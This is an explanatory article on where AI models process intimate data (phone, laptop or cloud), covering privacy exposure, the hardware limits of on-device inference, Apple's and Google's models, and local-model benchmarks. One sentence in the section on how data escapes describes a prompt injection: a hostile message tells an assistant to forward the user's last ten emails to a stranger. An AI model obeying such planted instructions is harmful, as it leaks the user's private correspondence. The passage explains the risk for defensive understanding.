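# On-Device and Cloud AI: Who Controls Models That Process Intimate Data

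## What intimate data is and where an AI model can process it

An AI model can run on hardware the user holds, such as a phone, laptop or home computer (on-device AI), or on a company's servers in a data centre (cloud AI). The choice matters most when the model processes data that people would hesitate to show a stranger. Models now process private messages, health readings, recorded speech, video and location, and some act on the results, for instance by sending an email or booking a table.

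A model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. During training, a developer runs large amounts of text, images or sound through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Inference is running the trained model on an input to get an output, and it is usually the stage at which the model processes a user's own data. Language models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word. Companies commonly charge by the number of input and output tokens, as *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes.

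An agent is a model that takes actions as well as answering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents more strictly, as systems that plan towards a goal, adapt over several steps and interact with their surroundings "with little to no human oversight". An assistant that asks before it books anything is a less autonomous kind of agent.

Intimate data has no settled definition. In *A New Compact for Sexual Privacy*, the law professor Danielle Keats Citron (2021) used the term for facts about a person's health and body, sexual life and gender, and closest relationships. A wider definition suits AI better, one that covers information about a person's body, mind, relationships, communications or movements, including what a model can infer from it. Citron argued that all personal data deserves strong protection because enough ordinary data lets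 others infer intimate facts.

### From signals to inferences

Text can reveal personal details that its writer never stated. Staab and colleagues showed that language models can infer a person's age, location and occupation from indirect clues, according to the review of earlier work in *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026). Many agents also store such material in a memory of past sessions. The same review describes an attack in which Wang and colleagues recovered private information from an agent's memory by sending it queries, without access to its internals.

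A heart-rate record can reveal illness. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Wearable Sensing Technologies* reports that early COVID-19 often raises the resting heart rate and reduces the variation between beats, sometimes before any symptom. The review *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine* cites a study of 63,153 people in which Mason and colleagues detected infections from smart-ring data 2.75 days before the wearers took a test. Their method caught 82% of infections (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 63% of people who had none (its specificity). That specificity is poor and would cause many false alarms. If 20 of every 1,000 wearers were infected, the method would flag about 16 of them along with about 363 uninfected people, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be right.

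Pregnancy can show up in wearable data. Researchers have known for about a century that it raises body temperature, as *Feasibility of continuous distal body temperature for passive, early pregnancy detection* recounts. Infection can raise it too, so a model can't tell from an upward drift in temperature alone whether the wearer is infected or pregnant. Messages and a calendar can help the model distinguish the two, but combining these sources is dangerous because it makes the guess both more accurate and more personal.

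Other signals capture people besides the user. A microphone in the home picks up whoever is in the room, and Citron describes digital assistants that record, transcribe and store conversations in bedrooms and bathrooms. Camera glasses mostly film people other than the wearer. Consumer headsets that measure brain activity are at an earlier stage, but *Wave of State Legislation Targets Mental Privacy and Neural Data* (2025), from the law firm Cooley, lists emotions, attention and preferences among the things that companies might infer from them. Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025) reports that Cathy Kipp, the legislator who sponsored Colorado's law on such data, asked what someone could read five years from now in data collected today. Her question applies to every stored signal, because a better model can find more in an old recording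 than anyone could when it was made.

The law gives some of this data special protection. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, prohibits processing data about health, sex life or sexual orientation unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Health data under the GDPR includes readings from fitness apps and wearables, according to Thomas Helbing's *Data Concerning Health (Article 4(15) GDPR)*. In the United States, Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont have passed laws on neural data, as Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* reports. Connecticut's definition covers only measurements of the central nervous system, according to *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (Spivack and Victory, 2025). Montana's also covers the peripheral nerves but excludes information derived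 from the downstream physical effects of neural activity, as Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) explains. Both definitions probably exclude heart-rate records.

### One request through an ordinary cloud service

Suppose an assistant can read a woman's messages, her calendar and the heart-rate data from her ring. Her resting heart rate has been up for nine days. She has told her sister that she is exhausted and can't face coffee, and the calendar reminder for her period has passed with nothing noted beside it. When she asks for help planning her week, the assistant infers that she may be ill or pregnant and offers to book a doctor's appointment. Assistants with this kind of access are arriving on ordinary phones, including Apple's Siri AI, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026).

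If the assistant uses ordinary cloud inference, its model runs on servers where the operator can technically read the input and the output.

On the device, the app gathers what its designers judged relevant, perhaps two weeks of messages, the calendar and daily heart-rate figures, and combines it with the user's question in a block of text called the context. Anyone holding the unlocked phone can read the same material, as can spyware or another app with the same permissions. This selection also determines how much data leaves the phone. A careful design might send only one line saying that her pulse has been high for nine days, while a careless one sends every message in full, including her sister's replies.

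The app encrypts the context before sending it over the network to the AI company. Her mobile carrier, or whoever runs the café's Wi-Fi, can see that her phone contacted the company, when it did so and roughly how much it sent, but cannot read the words. The company's servers hold the key, so they can decrypt the text.

**Server memory.** The server decrypts the context, splits it into tokens and keeps them in memory while the model works. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes two phases of this work. In prefill, the chip reads the whole context in a short burst. In decode, which takes longer, it generates the output one token at a time. During both phases, the operator's software can read the sister's reply and the pulse readings. An engineer with enough access rights could also read them, as could an intruder who has taken over the machine and, if the AI company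 rents its servers, possibly the firm that owns them. This exposure can be brief because later requests overwrite the memory, unless some software has kept a copy.

Many services keep a log, which is a stored record of what the system processed. Operators use logs to trace faults, look for misuse and show users their past conversations. Billing requires far less data. If the price depends on token counts, the operator only needs to keep the input and output token counts for each request. Storing the text is a separate decision, and it extends the exposure from a few seconds to as long as the record exists, during which the text could be leaked or obtained by court order.

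The assistant's encrypted reply brings new information to the phone, the suggestion that she may be pregnant. She did not type this and may not have thought of it yet. The inference is itself intimate data. It is stored in the chat history and in the log if there is one, and it may appear in a notification on her lock screen, where a colleague can see it. If she accepts the offer to book an appointment, the assistant sends the clinic her name, a time and probably a reason, which any company that runs the clinic's booking system can also read.

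Whether sharing intimate data breaches privacy depends on more than the number of readers. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a theory called contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by whether it fits the norms of its setting. For example, it is appropriate for a clinic to receive news of a possible pregnancy, but a private remark to a sister would seem out of place in the clinic's booking notes.

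Heart-rate readings from a wearable may already be in the manufacturer's cloud before an AI assistant processes them. *Biometrics of complete human pregnancy recorded by wearable devices* describes how this happened for people who wore a ring made by the Finnish company Oura. The ring sent its readings to the phone by Bluetooth, and the app forwarded them to Oura's cloud. Oura later copied the participants' data from its Amazon storage to the researchers' storage at a supercomputer centre in San Diego. Such stored data is very revealing. In *Temporal Trajectories in Sleep, Temperature Trends, Cardiorespiratory, and Activity Metrics*, Adaimi, Thigpen and colleagues (2025), all Oura employees, looked back over the pregnancies of 10,318 users, starting from before conception. Of these pregnancies, 4,955 had ended in loss before 20 weeks. Moving the assistant's model onto the phone would not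 remove the data from Oura's cloud.

Other arrangements change where data goes or who can read it. With on-device inference, the phone runs the model itself, so the context never crosses the network, although the booking still does. With protected cloud inference, the context still goes to a server, but the phone sends it only after receiving evidence that the server's design prevents the operator from reading it. Federated learning trains a shared model from updates that many devices compute on their own data. It doesn't change the path of the appointment request, but the company collects those updates instead of raw messages to improve the model.

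### Data, computation, action and authority

Each part of an AI system can be in a different place. In the appointment example, the parts are the stored data, the model's computation, a program that takes actions, and the authority to change any of these.

The program that acts is the one people most often confuse with the model. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* calls this program the executor. It assembles the context, calls the model, runs the tools and enforces a token limit. The device that performs inference is a separate part of the design and can be a separate machine. When the model's output calls for a tool, that device waits for the result. In the paper's engineering tasks, the tool is a simulation and the wait lasts from seconds to minutes. In the appointment example, the tool is the clinic's booking system, and the device does no work for this user until the system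 responds.

An assistant app can run on a laptop, and read files and click buttons there, while its model runs in a data centre. Every request then sends the context over the network to the server's memory and possibly its log. The app's maker may well call it local, but that is true only of the executor, the part that carries out actions on the laptop.

Authority covers the power to replace the model, rewrite its standing instructions, widen its permissions or withdraw it. It is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on a diagram of where the data goes. Suppose the phone's maker sends out an overnight update that makes the on-device assistant steer users towards a chain of clinics that pays for referrals. No message has left the phone, but the woman's assistant now partly serves someone else's interests. Encryption protects data in storage and in transit, as Sullivan (2026) observes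 in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, but it can't stop an assistant from misusing access it already has. If a user installs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, nobody else can change the copy on her disk unless she lets them.

Some common set-ups divide up like this:

| Set-up | Stored data | Model's computation | Program that acts | Authority to change it |
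|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web assistant linked to the user's accounts | Company's servers | Company's servers | Company's servers | The company |
| Laptop app that calls a cloud model | Laptop | Data centre | Laptop | The app's maker and the model's provider, each for its own part |
| Assistant built into a phone, with an on-device model | Phone | Phone | Phone | The phone's maker, through updates |
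| Open-weight model that the user installed | Laptop | Laptop | Laptop | The user |

The first three columns mostly settle who can see the data, and the last bears on who decides what the model does with it. In the example, the operator, its engineers, the clinic and anyone who later obtains the log could see the woman's data. Control over what the model does with it lies with whoever chose to let a raised pulse prompt a remark about pregnancy, whoever picked the clinic, and whoever can change either choice later.

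## How a model runs on a phone or laptop

If the woman's phone plans her week without a server, it has to do all of the model's arithmetic itself. The weights are kept in flash storage, the large, slow memory that holds photos and apps while the phone is off. The operating system copies them into working memory, which is much faster but much smaller. The processor then runs prefill on the prompt and decode for the reply, just as a server would.

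Decode is usually the slow part on a small machine. An ordinary model uses all of its weights to produce a single token, and the processor has room for only a tiny fraction of them at once. So it reads the whole set from working memory, produces a token, then reads the whole set again for the next one. This traffic puts a ceiling on the speed of the reply:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

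Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that working memory can deliver each second. A weight stored in 4 bits takes half a byte, so 3 billion weights take 1.5 GB and 20 billion take 10 GB. Apple (2026) gives the A20 Pro, the chip in the iPhone 18 Pro, 50% more bandwidth than its predecessor, the A19 Pro. MacRumors (2026) lists the older chip at 76.8 GB/s, which puts the new one at about 115 GB/s. Dividing gives these ceilings, in tokens per second:

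| Hardware | Memory bandwidth | 3 billion weights (1.5 GB) | 20 billion weights (10 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 60 GB/s | 40 | 6 |
| iPhone 18 Pro | about 115 GB/s | 77 | 12 |
| Apple M4 Max (laptop and desktop chip) | 546 GB/s | 364 | 55 |
| Nvidia B200 (data-centre chip) | 8,000 GB/s | 5,333 | 800 |

Even 12 tokens a second is faster than most people read. But an agent may write 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it acts, which would take the iPhone 18 Pro at least 26 seconds with the smaller model and nearly three minutes with the larger one. The larger one is hypothetical, because 10 GB of weights would leave a phone little or no memory for anything else.

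Real speeds fall below the ceiling but follow it fairly well. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on an iPhone 16 Pro and an M4 Max. The phone took 36.8 seconds per query and the M4 Max took 3.5, so the M4 Max was about 10.5 times as fast. Its memory bandwidth is 9.1 times that of the phone.

### Why memory runs short before arithmetic

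Each weight needs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. At 4 bits per weight, that is four operations for every byte the processor loads. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) compares this with an ordinary desktop or server processor, which can do about a trillion operations a second but load only about 50 GB in that time. The processor would need 20 operations per byte to stay busy, so it spends most of its time waiting for data.

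Phones have more compute relative to their memory bandwidth. The iPhone 16 Pro's AI accelerator is rated at 35 trillion operations a second, or roughly 580 for each byte that memory can deliver. Manufacturers' ratings overstate real speed, but even at a tenth of that rate the accelerator would sit mostly idle during decode. Apple doubled the number of accelerator cores in the A20 Pro, but only the chip's extra memory bandwidth raises the ceilings in the table.

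The accelerator does help with prefill. The whole prompt is available at that stage, so the processor can use each weight it loads for many tokens, and arithmetic speed is normally the limit, as *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) explains. Data centres get a similar benefit during decode by batching, which means loading a weight once and using it for many people's requests. A phone normally serves one person and one query at a time, as *MNN-AECS* (2025) points out, so it has nothing to batch.

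The simple ceiling leaves out two things that *LazyWeights* (2026) puts back:

time per token ≈ the larger of (bytes from memory ÷ memory bandwidth) and (arithmetic time) + (bytes from storage ÷ storage bandwidth)

On one of the two small computer boards in that paper, arithmetic was the slower term, and shrinking the weights saved little time. Memory is therefore usually the limit, but not always. The last term is zero until a model is too big for working memory, and then it accounts for most of the time.

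### Reading fewer bytes

Quantization is the most direct way to raise the ceiling. Software divides the weights into small blocks, replaces each weight with a short code, and stores one scale for the whole block. A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values, so the processor recovers an approximation of the original weight. Going from 16 bits to 4 raises the ceiling fourfold. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) rates this as worth more than a new generation of hardware.

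Storing the weights in fewer bits reduces accuracy somewhat. On the iPhone 16 Pro, Qwen3-4B answered 40.5% of the test questions correctly at 8 bits and 38.0% at 4 bits. The time per query fell from 55 seconds to 37, and the energy, calculated from time and power draw, fell from about 610 joules to 350. Halving the bytes cut the time by only a third, so reading weights can't have been the only thing taking time. On larger machines, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that going from 16 bits to 4 cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5 and lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points at each halving. They also argue that a model's size matters more than its precision, because a 14-billion-weight model at 4 bits narrowly beat a 4-billion-weight one at 16 bits on graduate-level questions, by 49.0% to 48.5%.

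A mixture-of-experts model also reads fewer bytes per token. Much of its network consists of parts called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Only the weights it uses for that token count towards the bandwidth ceiling. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has 120 billion weights and uses fewer than 20 billion per token. On the M4 Max it gave about as much accuracy per joule as Qwen3-8B, which has a fifteenth of the weights.

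A mixture-of-experts model must keep all its experts in working memory, because the next token may need different ones. Google's Gemma 4 26B activates 3.8 billion weights at a time, according to The Decoder. At 4 bits per weight, that is 1.9 GB per token, and an iPhone 18 Pro could in principle generate 60 tokens a second. But the complete model takes 13 GB, and Google aims it at servers and powerful computers.

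### Long contexts, heat and battery

The model also needs memory for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate numbers for every token in the context so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The model reads this cache again for each new token. A model with 36 layers that keeps 512 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each, needs about 37 kilobytes per token, or 150 MB for a context of 4,096 tokens. A context of 100,000 tokens would need 3.7 GB, more than twice the size of the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Reading both the weights and this larger cache for every token would cut the iPhone 18 Pro's ceiling from 77 tokens a second to 22.

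Short contexts need much less memory and computation. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) measured a 3-billion-parameter model on a OnePlus 12, an Android phone. The model used 2.4 GiB of memory in total with room for 4,096 tokens, and its speed dropped only slightly as the prompt grew from 512 tokens to 4,096. An app that passes the model one line about a raised pulse therefore runs faster than one that passes two weeks of messages.

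Heat is the next limit. A phone has no fan, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts a phone's power budget at roughly one to ten watts. Qwen3-4B at 4 bits drew 9.5 watts on the iPhone 16 Pro, near the top of that range. When a chip gets too hot, the phone slows it down, so a long job runs slower than a short test would suggest. Apple advertises up to 40% more sustained performance for the iPhone 18 Pro than for the previous model, thanks partly to a larger vapour chamber that spreads the heat. Notebookcheck's *Apple A20 Pro debuts with 7-core GPU, 32-core Neural Engine* advises waiting for independent tests.

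A typical phone battery holds something like 50,000 joules. At 350 joules a query, a full charge would cover about 140 queries if the phone did nothing else. That is fine for occasional questions but a poor fit for an assistant that reads every incoming message all day.

### Apple's 20-billion-parameter model in flash storage

In June 2026 Apple announced AFM 3, the third generation of its Apple Foundation Models, which it built with Google. Two of the five AFM 3 models run on devices. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, more than a phone can comfortably hold in working memory, so Apple keeps the full model in flash storage.

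Flash is far too slow for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. In *Lever*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give about 5 GB/s as the typical speed of smartphone flash, less than a twentieth of the iPhone 18 Pro's memory bandwidth. When they ran an 8-billion-parameter model from flash on a OnePlus 12, each token took 1.05 seconds, and the phone spent 0.95 seconds of that waiting for storage. They reduce the delay with speculative decoding, in which a small model in working memory drafts several tokens and the large model in flash checks them together, so one slow load can yield several tokens. This made generation 2.9 times as fast on average as plain loading from flash.

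Apple changed how often the model chooses its experts. A small block of the network selects a set of experts for the whole prompt. The phone copies these from flash into working memory, alongside a large group of shared experts that are always active. Together they form an ordinary dense model of 1 to 4 billion parameters, which generates tokens as fast as working memory allows. The block selects again periodically during the reply, and the phone replaces only the experts that have changed.

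If a swap involves a billion weights, or half a gigabyte at 4 bits, loading them from flash takes a tenth of a second. Swapping at every token would therefore limit the phone to at most ten tokens a second. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) reports, based on outside observation of the model on a Mac, that it reselected experts about every 32 tokens, which would spread the same delay to about 3 milliseconds per token. Selecting less often probably makes the experts fit somewhat less well when a reply changes subject, since the model keeps using the old ones until the next selection.

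The selection method comes from earlier research by Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025). In *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, they trained a language model jointly with a predictor that picks the parameters most relevant to the user's instruction. Apple also fixes the number of active parameters in advance for each feature, and its voices and dictation use 1 billion.

Simon found that the model and its safety filters held 2.0 GiB of working memory after a long request, against about 15 GiB for a comparable open model in the usual form. The file in flash was 4.95 GB, or about 2 bits per weight. On 20 maths problems, the model used about a third of the energy of the most efficient open model he ran, but it was the least accurate of the four models. Twenty problems is a tiny sample, though Apple also tells developers in its guide to avoid the on-device model for basic maths,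 code and logical reasoning. Simon ran these tests on a laptop with an M3 Max chip, and results may differ on a phone.

Apple has published human-preference results, which its own staff produced. In-house graders compared AFM 3 Core with its 2025 predecessor on text prompts and preferred the new model on 45.6% of them and the old one on 23.3%. Leaving out the prompts with no preference, the new model won about two times in three. That result belongs to the 3-billion-parameter Core. For Core Advanced, Apple has reported only speech results:

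| Test of Core Advanced | Earlier Apple system | Core Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text aloud, score out of 5 | 3.87 | 4.15 |
| Reading conversational text aloud, score out of 5 | 3.82 | 4.24 |
| Dictation, share of comparisons won | 17.6% | 44.7% |

In every case, Apple compared its models with its own older systems. When *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* appeared, the company had released no benchmark scores for AFM 3. The results are decent evidence that Apple's models improved in a year, but they don't show how they rank against other companies' models.

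Core Advanced also needs recent hardware. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* lists Macs and the iPhone 17 Pro, Pro Max and Air, but not the iPhone 16 Pro, which has 8 GB of memory.

### Google's smaller models

Google took a simpler approach, using models small enough to fit entirely in working memory. Its current system for Android phones, Gemini Nano 4, comes in two versions. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026), the Fast version is based on Gemma 4 E2B and the Full version on Gemma 4 E4B. Gemma is Google's open-weight family, and the E stands for "effective parameters", meaning those active during inference. After quantization, E2B takes up about 1.3 GB and E4B about 2.5 GB, according to The Decoder. A phone with 77 GB/s of bandwidth could therefore generate at most about 59 tokens a second with E2B and 31 with E4B.

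Google claims that the new version is up to four times as fast as the previous one and uses up to 60% less battery (Android Developers Blog, 2026). These are maximums, so typical gains may be smaller. Android Authority tested the Fast version and found it more accurate than its predecessor but much wordier. Longer replies take more tokens to generate, which offsets some of the gain in speed.

Some version of Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026, but Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*, counted only seven phones that supported Nano 4: four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung foldables. Apple and Google each compared their new model with their own older one, so their figures don't show which phone has the better model. Anyone can download and keep a copy of Gemma 4, whereas Core Advanced comes with the operating system, and Simon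 found no way to stay on a particular version.

### How data still gets out

When the model runs on the phone, the operator of the AI server can't read the user's data. The phone can still be accessed in other ways, and an assistant makes some of them more dangerous.

A locked phone with encrypted storage protects its contents reasonably well, but not from someone who can unlock it. When the data is intimate, that person is often a partner or parent who knows the passcode. Instead of scrolling through months of messages, they can now ask the assistant whether the phone's owner has told anyone she is pregnant. Spyware that controls the operating system can collect even more, because it can copy the context as the app assembles it, the reply as it appears, and anything the assistant remembers from earlier sessions.

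Other apps may not need to break in to read a user's data. If the assistant writes "antenatal appointment" in the calendar, every app with calendar access can read it. The assistant's own app may also send data elsewhere. Apple plans to let developers choose between its own models and alternatives such as Claude or Gemini through the same software framework, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. Two diary apps could therefore look alike, while one processes an entry on the phone and the other sends it to another company's data centre.

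Backups carry local data into the cloud too. A nightly backup can include the chat history, along with any guess the model made about a pregnancy. If the backup provider holds the encryption key, it can read the copy, and a court can order it to hand the copy over. Telemetry, the usage and fault reports that software sends to its maker, usually contains much less. But a crash report can include a fragment of memory containing the user's text, and even a record that someone opened a fertility feature at three in the morning is revealing.

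The assistant's own actions can also send data off the phone. Besides booking the appointment, it may search the web for "nausea and raised pulse early pregnancy", which discloses those details to the search engine. A hostile message can exploit the assistant's ability to act by including instructions for it, such as to forward the last ten emails to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, the emails leave the phone even though the model ran locally.

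Some assistants also send the request itself to a server. Apple lists Siri AI among the features that rely on server-side models and have daily usage limits, and its most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs only on protected servers. A user can partly check what stays local by putting the phone in aeroplane mode, since any AI feature that still works must be running on the device. This check won't detect an app that saves a copy of the data and uploads it when the connection returns.

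## How much work small models can take over from the cloud

Running the model on the phone keeps the woman's messages off the AI company's servers only if the small model answers well enough that neither she nor the app turns to the cloud instead. The largest test of this is *Intelligence per Watt*, the Stanford-led study that also timed Qwen3-4B on an iPhone. Saad-Falcon and colleagues put about a million queries to more than 20 local models, which they defined as models using at most 20 billion weights per token. Each query was a single prompt with a single reply. Half were prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT, collected in WildChat. Almost all the others came from NaturalReasoning, a set made up largely of science, computing and maths problems. The remaining 38,500 were questions from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level SuperGPQA.

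The study's main measure combines quality with electricity use:

intelligence per watt = share of queries answered correctly ÷ average power in watts

For each year, the team paired the best single local model with the best local chip. The power in the last column is accuracy divided by efficiency.

| Year | Model and chip | Queries answered correctly | Intelligence per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
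| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on an Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B on an Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on an Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Efficiency rose 5.3 times in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. But the 3.1 is the rise in accuracy and the 1.7 is the fall in power, and no experiment changed the model while keeping the chip fixed. Hardware can't explain the whole fall in power, because the same calculation gives about 350 watts for the Qwen3 models on the M4 Max, twice what GPT-OSS-120B drew on the same chip.

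Accuracy per watt also doesn't account for how long a query takes. An iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen3-4B delivered seven times as much accuracy per watt as an M4 Max, but it took ten times as long over each query. Battery life depends on joules, which are watts multiplied by seconds, and per joule the phone was only about twice as good. When the team measured progress per joule from April 2024 to August 2025, hardware contributed more than models, with a factor of 5.9 against about 3.

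### What lies behind the 88.7% figure

The study's best-known result is that local models can handle 88.7% of the queries. This is the share that at least one of the 20 or more models answered correctly, so it assumes a way to pick the right model for each query in advance, which nobody has yet. Lucky guesses also raise the figure. MMLU-Pro offers ten possible answers to each question, so if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The effect is smaller for real models, because they know a good deal and tend to make similar mistakes, but it isn't zero.

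Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge this effect. On three of the four test sets, the best of their local models beat the best of three frontier models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5), which they attribute to having many more local models to choose from. Their figures for perfect selection also vary. The 88.7% is close to the plain average of the scores on the four test sets, which gives two small exam sets as much weight as half a million chat prompts. An appendix table that counts the queries solved by at least one local model gives 98.4% for chat but only 63.0% for NaturalReasoning, where the main text has 88.3%. The two appendix figures average 80.7%, which is the share the team used to simulate a real service and seems the safer number to quote.

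The 71.3% figure avoids the selection problem because it comes from one model, GPT-OSS-120B. But that model takes up 63 GB, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), and Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran it on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. The iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB. Smaller models did worse. Qwen3-14B averaged 60.0%, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.5%, and Qwen3-4B, the only one of the three that suits a phone, averaged 49.6%.

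The grading of chat answers was also generous to local models. An open-ended prompt has no answer key, so the team used replies from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, as the reference. Another model compared each local reply with the reference, and a win or a tie counted as a correct answer. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 89.2% of chat prompts by this standard, and GPT-5 on only 81.9%. Few people would conclude that GPT-OSS-120B was the better model. A test like this can show that a reply is acceptable, but it can't reveal much about differences between good models. Where the questions had fixed answers, the frontier models were clearly ahead:

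| Test set | Best single local model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (chat prompts) | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 80.3% | 87.4% |
| NaturalReasoning (science, computing and maths) | 67.3% | 82.9% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level exams) | 50.5% | 66.5% |

The subject of a query matters as much as its difficulty. Local models covered more than 93% of queries in creative fields and about 60% in architecture and engineering. Almost half of the chat prompts concerned arts, design and media, where small models are strong, and fewer than 2% concerned healthcare. GPT-OSS-120B matched or beat the reference on 88.9% of those healthcare prompts, but it answered only 48.0% of the graduate-level healthcare questions correctly. A friendly, fluent reply about a raised pulse is therefore weak evidence that its medical content is sound. The study also provides little evidence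 about an assistant that reads two weeks of messages before it answers, since the main test used single prompts and excluded any longer than 32,000 characters.

### What a phone managed

Saad-Falcon and colleagues repeated part of the test on the iPhone 16 Pro. At 4-bit precision, Qwen3-4B scored 38.0% on the phone and 44.5% on the M4 Max. The researchers attribute the drop to how Apple's software compressed the weights and to limited memory. The other two models they tried on the phone, from Google and IBM, scored 32.0% and 28.5%. These scores come from a subset of the queries, so they aren't exactly comparable with the 71.3%, but the gap is large.

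A model can run on a phone with little loss of accuracy. *Nexus* (2026) compared a phone and a server running the same 8-bit file of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The phone answered 70 test items correctly and the server 73. However, the phone did not load models that would have left too little free memory, and it took 5 to 21 seconds to read a simple drawing, depending on the model, while the server took at most 2.

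Small models also fail in ways that accuracy scores don't capture. *Less Is More* (2026) describes an attempt to build a mobile word game in which an on-device model wrote short hints. The app needed each hint in JSON, a rigid text format that programs can read. Large cloud models almost always follow such an instruction, but the small ones sometimes cut the reply short, translated the field names into the player's language or put the wrong content into a valid file. A person reading a chat would ignore a stray label, but a program that expects a date in a certain place may crash or book the wrong day.

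The models that laptops can run have improved much faster than these phone results suggest. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists Qwen3.6 27B, released in April 2026, at 46 on a widely used index of model ability, where GPT-OSS-120B scores 33. Qwen3.6 27B needs only 15 GB of memory. The index measures full-precision versions running on servers, and the article puts the loss from 4-bit storage at one to three points. So a laptop with 32 GB of memory can now run a better model than GPT-OSS-120B, the one behind the 71.3%, though 15 GB is still too much for a phone.

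### Sending only the hard questions to the cloud

If local models can answer most queries but not all, a program can decide which ones to send to a larger model, which is called routing. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of traffic, 80.2 million queries, for a service with four small models running on M4 Max machines and Qwen3-235B in a data centre. They compared this setup with sending every query to Qwen3-235B.

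| Router | Energy saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80.4% | 73.8% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 59.0% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 44.5% |

Each realistic router saves almost exactly its accuracy multiplied by the perfect router's saving. For example, 0.8 × 80.4 gives 64.3. This is because the simulation assumes that every misrouted query goes to the large model and gets a good answer there, so a mistake only loses a possible saving.

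Real routers sometimes send easy questions to the cloud, which wastes energy and exposes data unnecessarily. They also sometimes send hard questions to the small model, which then gives a wrong answer that someone has to notice before the cloud can correct it. In the simulation, 19.3% of queries were too hard for the local models. If a router misjudged a fifth of those and nothing caught the errors, about 3.9% of all queries would get a bad answer, or roughly 3 million a day. A second model could check each reply, but both the check and the failed first attempt use energy.

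The savings come mainly from using smaller models, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out, rather than from moving the work to people's own machines. Running the same model, an Nvidia B200 in a data centre delivered 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max, even without the further gain from batching. A company that cared only about energy could keep the router and the small models in its data centre and save more. The cost figures are based on what an online marketplace charged for hosted models in August 2025, when Qwen3-4B was free, so they don't show what a user would pay for electricity.

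The results most relevant to phones are those for local models limited to 4 billion weights. With these models, ideal routing saved 63.5% of the energy on chat prompts and 46.3% on reasoning problems, so a phone-sized model could take over a substantial amount of work. For people with intimate data, though, which queries leave the device matters more than how many stay. If queries are routed only by difficulty, a question about pregnancy may well go to the cloud while a request for a short poem stays on the phone.

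### Tasks with many steps

An agent has to get a series of actions right, so small error rates compound. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from errors, it will finish a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. Two models that seem almost equal on single questions can therefore perform very differently as agents.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues added a small test of this kind, which they call a sanity check, with 165 research-style tasks that require tools (the GAIA benchmark) and 80 command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2). The strongest model they ran on the M4 Max, MiniMax-M2.5, completed 14.2% of the GAIA tasks and 37.5% of the command-line tasks. On a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, the same model completed 16.4% and 39.7%. The Mac took about 11 times as long as the server. They conclude that the patterns from single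 questions broadly carry over, which is fair for efficiency. But the comparison shows only that the same model scores about two points lower on a Mac, not how a local model compares with a frontier one, and the local agent failed most of the tasks.

Later work shows the effect of model size much more clearly. In *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026) tested models on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across simulated apps. Each model worked in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command.

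| Model running the whole task | Approximate size at 4 bits | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 billion weights | under 1 GB | none |
| Under 5 billion weights | under 2.5 GB | at most 5.9% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 45.2% |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 6 GB | 73% |
| Qwen 3.6, 27 billion | 15 GB | 81.0% |

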